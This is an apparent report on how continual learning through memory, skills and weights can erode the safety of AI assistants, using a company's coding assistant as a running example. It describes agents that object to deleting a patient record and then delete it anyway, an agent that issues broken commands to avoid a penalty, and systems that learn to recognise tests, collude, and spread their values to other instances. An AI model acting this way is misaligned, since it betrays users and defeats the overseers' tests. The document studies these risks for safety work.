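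They concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work on their own for long periods, and that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward step by step, before a machine built to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Real-world experiments also take time, which might slow AI self-improvement. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. This kind of correction only works if people object to the harm, and many people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it.

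Silver is pursuing this programme at a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Its investor Sequoia Capital describes the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as reinforcement learning without pre-training or human data.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, want to automate a different part of human direction, namely the decisions that engineers make about training. Today engineers collect the data, choose the order of the training stages and watch the results. In the proposed design, System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides which of them learns from what, and when. M monitors summary signals such as prediction errors, and opens or closes the paths along which data flow. One step of learning looks like this:

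*A*ᵢ₊₁, *B*ᵢ₊₁ = Update(*M*, *A*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ, *Env*)

Here *i* counts the steps and *Env* is the environment. *M* has no subscript because it stays fixed for the agent's whole life. An outer process modelled on evolution would design *M*, along with the starting states of *A* and *B*, by running millions of simulated lives and favouring high-scoring agents. People would write the scoring rule and build the environments, and the process would produce everything else.

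Under this design, people would direct the agent mainly through a few choices they make before it starts work. A fixed M could help overseers, since they could examine it once and know that it wouldn't change. But M can also give a lesson more weight if the teacher seems important or trustworthy. It therefore contains its own ranking of teachers' authority, which comes from simulated evolution and may not match the operator's.

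Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between adaptability and controllability, and suggest auditing the agent and keeping the ability to intervene in or constrain M. They also warn that an agent may pursue internal signals, such as curiosity, after they stop serving their purpose, much as animals become addicted. They think fully autonomous, broad-ranging learners are "probably decades away", so for now M is a research proposal that no operator has to manage.

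### Three routes to changed goals

A system's goals could also change without anyone designing it to change them. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests this might happen through rewards the system receives at work, reflection, or the spread of goals between instances. The essay relies mostly on argument, and there is much better evidence for the effect of rewards than for the other two.

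During training, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct. Once the system learns on the job, it learns from whatever conduct the work rewards. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their employers reward billable hours, and to salespeople who become better at manipulation. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, so the reward favoured concealment.

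The GPT-4o update supports this concern, as does Cursor's coding agent, which learned to issue broken commands to avoid a penalty. Both cases show that a badly chosen signal changes behaviour, but not that the system acquired a goal it would pursue in unrelated work, which would have to be measured separately. The essay suggests that, as a safeguard, developers could add a small amount of training in good character before each daily release.

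Once a system can remember its conclusions, reflection can change its goals. Suppose the coding assistant has instructions to be thorough and quick, and one day it can't be both. It reasons that speed helps the engineers more and saves the note "When in doubt, prefer speed." It then starts the next session ranking speed above thoroughness, although the operator never chose that order.

The essay is about a larger version of this, which Richard Ngo calls "value systematization", in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. In Ngo's example, people start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care above all about maximising welfare. The same process can lead someone to extend moral concern to animals or, in an extreme form, to justify mass murder as a way to end suffering.

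Researchers disagree about whether agents will question their top-level goals. Some argue that they need not, because an agent can work out how to do something without asking whether it's worth doing, and developers can train agents not to question instructions. The essay replies that planning often means deciding whether a subgoal is worthwhile, so capable agents will already have the habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that the step from subgoals to top-level goals is less obvious, but describes several situations that could prompt it. Instructions may conflict, a situation may arise in which nobody has said what people want, or the agent's picture of the world may change. The philosopher Derek Parfit's picture changed in this way when he concluded that personal identity is just psychological continuity. He argued from this that people have no good reason to care greatly about their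 own future while ignoring everyone else's.

AI developers take different positions on this too. In its constitution for Claude, which the essay quotes, Anthropic invites the model to reflect on its values until it endorses them, and asks to hear about any disagreement. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which its models should not pursue on their own initiative. It also doesn't want them to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. Anthropic's approach gives a learning model more opportunities to re-examine its goals, and may also produce values that hold up when no instruction applies. To compare the two approaches, someone would have to let otherwise identical agents learn on the job for months. In the meantime, an operator can remove one of the triggers by stating which instruction takes priority when two conflict.

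The remaining route is transmission from one instance to another. So far this has mostly required human go-betweens. The essay cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopt. These personas persuade users to call them up in other chats and to share prompts that help other people do the same. Shared memory would make human go-betweens unnecessary.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, whose argument the essay summarises, thinks dangerous values would have an advantage here, because an instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later instances, while most other values provide no such reason. In the documented cases where language models tried to influence the training data of other models, they were playing characters that valued their own survival or replication. This fits Mallen's argument but is far from showing that such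 values would spread through a company's shared notes. Ordinary mistakes can spread there without any motive, and limiting who can write to shared memory guards against both mistakes and dangerous values.

### Faster correction and its limits

Continual learning might also make a system easier to direct. If an agent mishandles a new situation, people could quickly retrain it. The essay suggests that this could work better than the usual fix of adding a line to the standing instructions, but that a learning method that works well for skills may not work as well for good conduct. In the GPT-4o case, the quick fixes were changing the instructions and returning to an older version, and neither required a model that learns in use.

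A system with lasting memory could also explain its past actions better. Some current models lose their record of reasoning after they answer, and long conversations may get cut short, so a model asked to admit a mistake may no longer have the relevant information. Lasting memory would fill that gap if the model reports honestly. If overseers can read the memory, they can compare the explanation with it.

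Repeated correction can also give a false sense of progress, because people correct only the faults they find. Suppose learning introduces ten new faults a month, and the operator's monthly checks detect eight of them, which the operator fixes. After a year the system has 24 undetected faults, but the twelfth check detects eight faults, just as the first did. The same problem arises whenever some faults escape every check and learning keeps adding more. Correction through training may also teach the system to avoid a behaviour only in the situations that the checks cover. Running the same checks more often solves neither problem, so the operator needs new checks that measure something different.

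### What the operator has to decide

The operator should start by listing the instructions that learning must not change. Keeping them in a file that the system can't edit protects the wording, but not the system's response to it, because learning can change *z* while every word of *x* stays the same. The most important rules therefore need enforcement by ordinary software outside the model. For the coding assistant, the list might begin like this:

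| Instruction | May learning change it? | What keeps it in force |
|---|---|---|
| Run the payment tests before every release | No | The release software rejects untested code |
| Keep customer data inside the company | No | The assistant's account can't send data out |
| Ask before deleting files | No | A locked instruction file and regular tests |
| Follow the engineer's preferred code style | Yes, for that engineer only | Notes that she can read and delete |

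Stored notes also need a level of authority. A note that records one engineer's wishes should carry only her authority, and the software can label it that way when adding it to the context window. Her remark about slow tests could then affect her own drafts but not the shared release procedure.

The operator also has to decide who owns the learning signal. That person approves what counts as success, which examples the system may learn from and how much weight each signal gets. At the coding assistant's company, the owner might exclude any accepted change that hadn't gone through the payment tests, which would keep the Monday session out of that night's training. The owner should answer to whoever is responsible for the software's quality, because a manager who is judged on speed has a reason to reward speed. Customers also have some influence over a supplier's signal. OpenAI has publicly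 committed to optimising its models' responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, and a customer can ask other suppliers for a similar commitment.

Finally, the operator has to test whether the system still follows instructions that conflict with what it has learned. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios that covers as much of the spec as possible, is a useful example. For a learning system, the most informative scenarios set an instruction against a habit that the signal rewards. The tester might tell the assistant to run a slow test while an engineer waits, then, for comparison, give the same scenario to the version the company originally approved.

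When an assistant's habits match its instructions, it is hard to tell which it is following. The tester should therefore reverse some harmless instructions, for example by asking for long explanations one day and short ones the next. If the assistant's behaviour doesn't change with the instruction, it is following a habit. The test also needs many trials, because an assistant that ignores an instruction 5 per cent of the time still has a 36 per cent chance of passing all of 20 independent trials, and about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 60. The people who run these tests should be able to stop the nightly training because something seems wrong, even when the scores are good. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the clearest warning it had came from a few testers who felt the model was slightly off.

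## Judging how far learning can shift behaviour

The GPT-4o testers noticed a change that nobody had measured. In the experiments below, researchers measured such changes by letting a system learn, then counting how often it carried out harmful requests, leaked private data or skipped a check. Most found that behaviour got worse, sometimes by a lot. But none followed a real product through months of ordinary use, so an operator needs to know how each result arose before applying it to a system like the coding assistant.

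### Telling learning apart from a change in the work

A growing number of bad outputs doesn't prove that a system has drifted. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American company then heading for collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information accumulated over time, but they also did so for a copy of the assistant without memory. The emails had become more frequent and more sensitive.

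To isolate the effect of learning, researchers keep the test inputs fixed and change only the system's internal state *z*. For a fixed set of inputs, the shift is

Δ = average over *x* of [P(bad output | *z*, *x*) − P(bad output | *z*₀, *x*)],

where *z*₀ is the state at release. A Δ of 0.05 means five extra bad outputs per hundred test inputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs the researchers choose, so a large shift on harmful requests may come with a tiny one on routine work.

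It also matters whether the change is intended. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate unintended change through ordinary use from deliberate steering, in which somebody picks the system's experiences to change its behaviour. For example, a medical assistant that learns from many empathetic conversations might become worse at reasoning about patient privacy without anyone wanting that. Deliberate steering can lead to the same behaviour, but every operator has to expect unintended change because it can happen without an attacker.

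### Within a single session

Even a frozen model can depart from its stated intentions during a long task. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models tools to read files, write files and run code, with up to ten turns per task. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models objected, but four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) then used the tools anyway. In one logged case, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database repeatedly, and then wrote code to remove the record.

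Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused and took no action. It also never got stuck repeating a step on any of the study's four tasks, and Llama-3 was just as consistent. However, each model attempted this task only once in the main setting, and all seven models are now old. The scoring rule expected no tool calls on harmful tasks, so an agent that only opened the file failed, just like one that tried to delete the record. Yu and colleagues say that the gap between words and actions doesn't directly measure drift over time, so their result is more useful as a warning against counting refusals by reading what the agent writes.

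Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, did measure a shift caused by recent experience. They fed a model's earlier choices and rewards back into its context window as it solved mathematics problems. Using a coding tool cost 0.7 units, and reasoning without it cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On an easy problem that the model can solve either way, it therefore nets 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, the tool pays for itself when

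5(p_tool − p_unaided) > 0.7 − 0.2,

where each *p* is the chance of a correct answer. So it is worth using if it raises that chance by more than ten percentage points.

After a few easy problems, the models carried the habit of answering without the tool over to hard ones. One version of a model with four billion weights had received extra reward for tool use during training. It used the tool on 57.3 per cent of hard problems at the start but on only 17.2 per cent after five easy ones, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. The researchers had set the rewards to favour the shortcut, and they measured neither refusals nor harm. Still, the habit resembles that of the database agent in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, which began answering without first querying the data.

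In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, bad behaviour declined when it went unrewarded. Eight copies of a model chose whether to collude. Colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if enough others joined in and by 0.8 if not, while abstainers kept what they had. When two or four colluders were enough, early success drew in more of the group. When the scheme needed six or eight, early failures reduced the collusion rate, often to nearly zero by the third round.

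### Through stored memory

The largest reported fall in refusals through stored memory comes from a coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The agent worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts, while the 480 billion weights of its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder, stayed fixed. The researchers then asked it for malicious code. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so more than half of the requests it stopped refusing ended in failed attempts. Adding an instruction to treat memories only as references brought refusals back up to 66.9 per cent.

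The agent did accumulate these strategies, but over only three rounds and with no users. Any long addition to the prompt might also distract a model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience from harmless web tasks, retrieved three entries at each step, and then faced harmful web tasks. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each agent carried out.

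| Model | Before learning | With memories of harmless tasks | Equally long prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So the content of the memories caused most of the decline in safety. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to every memory describing how to complete a task and none describing a refusal. Retrieving more entries made GPT-4o even less safe, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. When the agents also stored examples of refusing, they did less harm but began to refuse harmless requests.

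Part of the increase occurred because the agent became more able to complete tasks, not more willing to cause harm. The researchers examined cases from simulated household tasks where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 38.9 per cent of these cases occurred mainly because the memories taught the agent the correct output format. Not knowing the format had previously stopped it from completing the task. An operator would care about these cases too, since the harm is the same, but they don't show that the model had become less likely to refuse.

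Memory design affects how quickly problems grow. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight designs on simulated office work at a medical practice and a university registrar. They saved the memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 requests to each saved copy. They counted a violation only if a copy without memory avoided it and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. The violation rate climbed to between 30 and 50 per cent with designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed flat, often between 10 and 20 per cent, with one that favoured recent material. These rates are much higher than an office should expect, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

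Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a second experiment that was closer to the case of the coding assistant. They used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a person's own computer, and filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine conversation between developers. The agents then did 20 ordinary programming jobs, such as running a health check on a service. As the memory grew, the agents exposed login credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4 came to expose credentials in two of the 20 jobs (10 per cent) on OpenClaw and six (30 per cent) on SecLaw. The researchers had written the memories in advance, so the experiment only simulated weeks of use, though it ran on real agent software.

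Giving a model ready-made memories can reveal some problems. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way. The median model failed 53 per cent of tests for bringing a memory into a conversation where it didn't belong, and 97 per cent of tests for using memories to reinforce the user's biases. The tests don't measure how a model's behaviour changes as memories build up.

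Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The researchers used only ten test requests each time, so the measurements are rough, but they could identify the experience that caused the change from the logs.

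### Through skills, tools and working instructions

Agents that rewrite their own procedures can complete more work and still become less safe. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated personal assistant with access to email, calendars, health records and finances. The assistant received ordinary requests with feedback, and could change either its working instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. They then stopped the learning and compared the agent with a copy that had never learned. Across three models, learning raised the share of later tasks completed from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent.

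The agents that had learned failed 43.9 per cent of 720 safety tests, and the copies failed none. That contrast exaggerates the effect of learning, because an automated search had revised the tasks to find cases where learning caused a failure and the copy stayed safe. The counts from all the versions the search tried are more informative. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32 per cent), and the copies failed 833 of the same number (about 24 per cent).

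Both failed on 591 of these versions, only the learning agent failed on 514, and only the copy failed on 242. So learning removed almost half as many failures as it added. These counts come from a deliberate search for failures, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often failures would occur in normal work.

In the 720 selected tests, changes to tools and skills led to failures 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for working instructions and 37.1 per cent for memory. In one case, the agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive data only when someone asked it to, rather than by default, and the fault carried over into later tasks. Results also varied by model, with Kimi K2.5 failing 60.8 per cent of the tests and GPT 5.6 Luna 30.0 per cent.

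A procedure can do damage without containing anything that looks unsafe. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise an agent's workflow for coding scores over 20 rounds. The winning workflow produced three answers and combined them into one, and a person reviewing it line by line would probably have approved it. Yet refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the model was the same. The combining step favoured detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was malicious.

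### Through weights

Direct evidence on models that update their own weights is scarcer. Shao and colleagues examined systems that generate their own training tasks. In one method, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but scores on standard safety tests fell for every model they examined. The decline was gradual in two models with seven billion weights that they tracked over 200 training steps. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training.

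Several of these were "base" models, which developers release before teaching them to behave as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose. A more telling case is a seven-billion-weight agent that operates a computer. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. These systems did train themselves, but in a laboratory, and their learning signal came from invented tasks rather than customers.

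Other evidence comes from one-off fine-tuning of finished models. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless. Das and colleagues cite a similar result from January 2026, in which training a model to be more helpful made it worse at handling private information. These results suggest that nightly training on harmless code could also weaken refusals, but hundreds of small rounds of training may have a different effect from one large round, since each may add to or partly undo the one before.

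Training on one subject can also affect behaviour in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning models on insecure code made them misbehave in areas unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues point out that Betley's team deliberately selected insecure examples. The coding assistant could also learn from insecure code if engineers accept it, but such code would make up only part of its training data.

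Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a less harmful example, in which a developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality and the model began to refer to goblins more often. The developer had not intended this, and a test of whether the model sounded nerdy would have missed it. Both this case and emergent misalignment came from one-off training, so they show that side effects can spread, but not how fast they would build up in a system that trains every night.

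The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how user feedback might gradually weaken a model's refusals. Some users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as authorised security testing. If a model learns from user satisfaction, it may come to treat any objection as a reason to comply. This is plausible, especially after GPT-4o, but it is a thought experiment unsupported by measurements.

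### When somebody steers the learning

People can exploit a system's ability to learn to make it misbehave. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that turn past work into reusable skills. They mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones, then opened a fresh session with only harmless requests. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tested saved at least some unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into the new session. Without any saved skills, the agents had handled those harmless requests safely.

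So one person's misuse can affect another person's innocent request if the two share what the system learns. Checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when it reused it cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent on one of the agents. All the agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the researchers controlled how many harmful requests each one received. Their figures measure vulnerability to steering, so they shouldn't be averaged with the results on ordinary drift, which is the problem an office faces when nobody tries to misuse the system.

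### How much weight the numbers can bear

The direction of the results is fairly consistent. Several groups, using different models and tests, found that learning from harmless work made agents more likely to do harm. The effect appeared in both large and small models, and Zhao and colleagues ruled out prompt length as the explanation.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Many of the researchers were looking for failures and chose tests that would reveal them. Most runs were short, such as three rounds of repairs or 200 training steps, and other language models did much of the scoring. None of the experiments includes the frontier models released in November 2026. Resistance also varies widely between models, even those from the same developer. In the tests on OpenClaw and SecLaw, credential leaks rose least with Claude Opus 4.6 and most with Claude Haiku 4.5.

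Some trained behaviour also lasts. Han and colleagues gave each agent in a bargaining game a side and counted how often it acted against that side's interests. A model they had trained to stick to its role rarely broke role throughout six rounds, while the same model without that training did so more and more often. In the mathematics experiment, however, the models with extra training lost more accuracy than the original. Earlier training may hold better when experience doesn't reward departures from it, but two small experiments aren't enough to establish that.

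### What this means for the coding assistant

The company can't apply the percentages from these experiments to its own assistant. But it can assume that harmless work may still change the assistant's behaviour. Three months without an attack are no reason to trust the refusal results from before release, because the assistant has spent those months collecting examples of completed tasks.

How often a situation arises matters as much as how far behaviour shifts. Suppose the engineers make five clearly harmful requests a year, and learning raises the assistant's compliance from 17 to 22 per cent, as it did for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. That adds one harmful act every four years on average. If the assistant also does 10,000 jobs a year that involve credentials, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the leak rate adds ten leaks a year. The yearly counts and the leak figure are invented. For a company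 of trusted engineers, careless handling of credentials or skipped tests is probably the more pressing risk. A service open to the public would receive far more harmful requests.

The shared skill files and saved scripts deserve attention first. Das and colleagues found the most failures where agents wrote tools and skills, and at this company a faulty skill reaches all 200 engineers. The notes are less risky because each set serves one engineer. The company could reduce that risk further by having the assistant favour recent notes, though it would then forget some useful older ones.

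The nightly adapter is the hardest part to judge, because the experiments on self-training used other learning signals and Cursor's published results for a similar product don't cover refusals. Training a small adapter on accepted code might barely affect safety, or might weaken it gradually over many nights. The company would have to measure this on its own system.

It would also have to measure the parts' combined effect. Das and colleagues let each agent change only one part of itself, whereas this assistant changes its notes, skills and weights in the same week. The separate effects might add up, or one might offset another, as in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where an adapter restored some of the checks that stored attempts had discouraged.

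## Testing a system that will differ from the one tested

The company with the coding assistant has to measure drift on its own system, but the assistant keeps learning while the tests run, so the results gradually go out of date.

### How test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. CodeBot's weights change as programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and has only limited ability to exploit known software flaws. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them, although nobody intended to teach it that. Its refusals weaken as it learns from users who object to them. It may also learn to recognise the formal wording and systematic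 probing of a safety test, and behave more cautiously when it does.

Repeating the tests would reveal the new abilities and the weaker refusals, but not that CodeBot behaves differently under test, because it would be under test each time. All three scenarios are hypothetical, though the experiments with stored strategies and self-training found real falls in refusals. The Initiative writes that an evaluation of such a system has a "half-life". The comparison is loose, because a radioactive substance decays at a known rate, while nobody can yet calculate how quickly a safety test goes out of date.

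In her February 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that current evaluations cost too much to repeat continually. She imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. Together, those companies would produce 720,000 versions a day.

Even one update a night is too fast for a thorough test. Suppose the company copies its assistant on Monday morning and runs a test suite that takes four days. By Friday morning, when the results arrive, the assistant has trained on four more nights, so the report describes a version four updates old. If the company starts the next test at once, the results arrive on Tuesday morning, when the first report is eight updates out of date.

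Frequent testing can also make a test less reliable. Chan and the Initiative both warn that a system may learn from the evaluations and become better at passing them without becoming safer. The company can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off and deleting it afterwards. But if the company keeps whichever updates score well on one fixed test, it still gradually selects for an assistant that does well on that test. It therefore needs some test questions that it doesn't use to choose updates.

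Chan suggests adapting metamorphic testing, a method that needs fewer resources. It checks that irrelevant changes to a task don't affect the system's behaviour. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws change. The company could give its assistant the same task involving a password twice, worded once as a formal test and once as a hurried request from an engineer. If the assistant handled the password more carefully in the formal version, it might be recognising tests. Chan adds that nobody has yet applied the method to continual learning and that it probably isn't enough by itself.

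### Months of memory that don't exist yet

Automated tools such as Petri can put a frozen model through thousands of scenarios before release. To test a learning system this way, developers would need to give it the memories it will have after months of work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's point that developers may be able to write a memory bank of the right size, but will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one. Notes invented separately would lack those connections. In the coding assistant, for example, a remark about slow tests becomes a note, and the note changes how the assistant prepares a release. The release happens to go well, and a month later the assistant concludes that the tests were unnecessary.

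Once a system has been running for a while, its operator can test a copy of its real memory. The copy contains the actual chains of events, but only those so far, and it comes too late to inform the decision to release the system.

### Dangerous knowledge the system can learn later

Some developers filter dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it and can't help with it. The same essay, citing work by O'Brien and colleagues from 2025, calls this the strongest current defence against people who retrain a model to do harm. A model that doesn't learn after release can still look up the missing material, but it can absorb and combine only a limited amount within its context window. A model that keeps learning could absorb all of it over time.

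The operator could also filter what the system learns from after release, but an attacker can supply harmful material one piece at a time. Harmful patterns are much easier to find in today's commercial retraining services, where the filter can examine a customer's whole dataset at once. Filtering the original training data may still give a model better tendencies early in training, but it protects much less against later misuse.

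The same applies to information about the system's own safeguards. A developer can leave descriptions of its monitoring methods out of the training data, but the system may still read about them after release.

A system's ignorance is a poor basis for a lasting safety claim, because the system may go on to learn what it lacks. If only a lack of certain knowledge keeps a system from giving useful help with a weapon, testers should teach that knowledge to isolated copies and measure what they can do with it.

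### Simulating months of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every update would be ideal. Researchers can do it in traditional continual learning, where one system learns a series of well-defined tasks. They consider it infeasible for a general-purpose assistant that learns often and separately for each user, because there are too many tasks and too many copies. They propose simulating long use before release instead:

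1. The evaluators start many copies of the system and let each one work through many sessions.
2. They vary the experiences. Some copies follow a script, some deal with simulated users who react to what the system does, and some choose their own next task.
3. They vary the feedback, which may come from fixed rules, imitated human reactions or the system's own reflection. The system learns through all the mechanisms it would have in real use.
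4. At regular intervals they pause learning and test both what each copy can do and what it tends to do.
5. They map the results to estimate how often ordinary use leads to unacceptable behaviour, and how easily an attacker could push a well-behaved copy there.

For the coding assistant, some simulated engineers might insist that it run every test, while others praise it for working quickly. The evaluators could measure how often it leaks passwords or skips tests after 10, 30 and 90 simulated nights. Records of how its behavior changed can also help train programs that forecast how a system in use will change.

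One objection to simulating long use is that developers already do something similar when they retrain and attack a model before release to find out what it could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this practice ignores the particular experiences a system will have in use. Another objection is that filtering a system's outputs is enough, but they answer that filters may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. A third is that nobody can test every agent that users build around a model. The researchers accept this, but see simulated long use as part of the answer because those agents learn too, at least within a session. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that anyone can simulate users well enough for the results to apply to real use.

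Several groups have published tests of learning over time since the proposal appeared in May 2026. EvoPathBench, from *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to the proposal in design and uses simulated financial trading. It contains 1,800 sequences of tasks, each with five opportunities to learn. Before the first opportunity and after each one, the researchers freeze the agent's memories or skills and test a copy on tasks it can't learn from. They compare the results with those of an agent that never learns and those of the same agent without access to what it stored.

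This benchmark gives a good reason to look at individual paths. Agents using a method called SkillOpt lost some of an earlier skill on 20.8 per cent of paths, compared with 23.6 per cent for agents that didn't learn. But when the SkillOpt agents lost skill, they lost about 80 per cent more. An operator who counted only how often performance fell would have preferred SkillOpt and missed its larger losses.

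EvoPathBench measures trading skill, and other recent benchmarks also concentrate on ability rather than safety. *AhaBench* (2026) tests whether solving one mystery or calculation helps an agent with the next. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system passed 47.7 per cent of levels and completed all five levels in only 23.3 per cent of tasks. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 683 papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) and found little work that retests an agent after it resumes learning. Researchers therefore have techniques for following a system over time but have rarely applied them to safety.

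### Small differences that grow

Simulated paths help to predict real ones only if similar experiences lead to similar behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may not hold. In a chaotic system such as the weather, the distance between two almost identical starting points grows exponentially:

*d*ₙ = *d*₀ × 2ⁿ

Here *d*₀ is the initial difference, *n* is the number of updates, and the difference is assumed to double with each one. After ten updates, the difference is 1,024 times as large. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only three or four updates.

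Nobody has shown that AI assistants behave like this over months of use, but small random differences can matter. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents three times on the same tasks in the same order. Adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On map tasks, one type of memory widened the gap between the best and worst run from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

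Chance explains part of what happened on those tasks. When a map website failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere's surface. The estimate was occasionally right, so the agent saved the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent later used the formula instead of the site's route planner.

The order of experiences mattered too. One memory method raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points when the tasks ran roughly from easy to hard, although that gain could have been chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered it by 4.5 points. Testers should therefore repeat each simulated history several times and also vary the order of the experiences in it.

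Some divergence happens without any long-term learning. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a small OpenAI model its own output for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of similar texts about 35 per cent of the time. This single-author preprint examined wording, not conduct. It does not prove chaos, since ordinary randomness also separates runs. Testers need to compare any difference they find with the differences between undisturbed runs before they attribute it to a particular experience.

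### More than one stable end state

A learning system may also settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, known in dynamical-systems theory as attractors, depending on where it starts. Repeated tests from similar starting points may therefore reveal only one of these patterns, just as balls released on the same slope all roll into the same valley.

Suppose the coding assistant skips a slow test with probability *q*, and each week's feedback reinforces whatever it already does more often. As a simple model, let the odds of skipping, *q*/(1 − *q*), square every week. An assistant that starts by skipping 45 per cent of slow tests skips about 0.2 per cent after five weeks, while one that starts at 55 per cent skips about 99.8 per cent. If every copy in a simulation started below 50 per cent, they would all end up rarely skipping tests, however many copies there were.

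Real users might correct a system's bad pattern of behavior or reinforce it. Engineers who like quick answers might keep rewarding the system for skipping tests, while an unexpected failure might make them demand more care. An attacker could look for an unusual sequence of requests that leads to the bad pattern, and the system might keep behaving that way after the attacker has left.

Sceptics think no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this may be true but want evidence from existing systems first. They also suggest designing update rules that shrink the differences between copies. If each update halved the distance between two copies, their starting points would soon hardly matter. It is unclear whether such a system could still learn enough from each customer to be useful.

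### What 300 good paths can establish

If testers find one learning history that leads to a confirmed failure, they have shown that the system can go wrong. However many histories go well, the system might still fail after one that nobody tried, so successful tests can only put a likely upper limit on how common failures are.

Suppose a supplier sells the coding assistant to 10,000 companies, and each company's copy learns separately. Before release, the supplier simulates a year of use at 300 companies and finds no failures. If each path has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent paths is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

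(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099.

The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent, which would mean up to about 100 failures among the 10,000 companies. To lower the upper bound to 0.1 per cent, or ten companies, the supplier would need to test about 3,000 paths without a failure.

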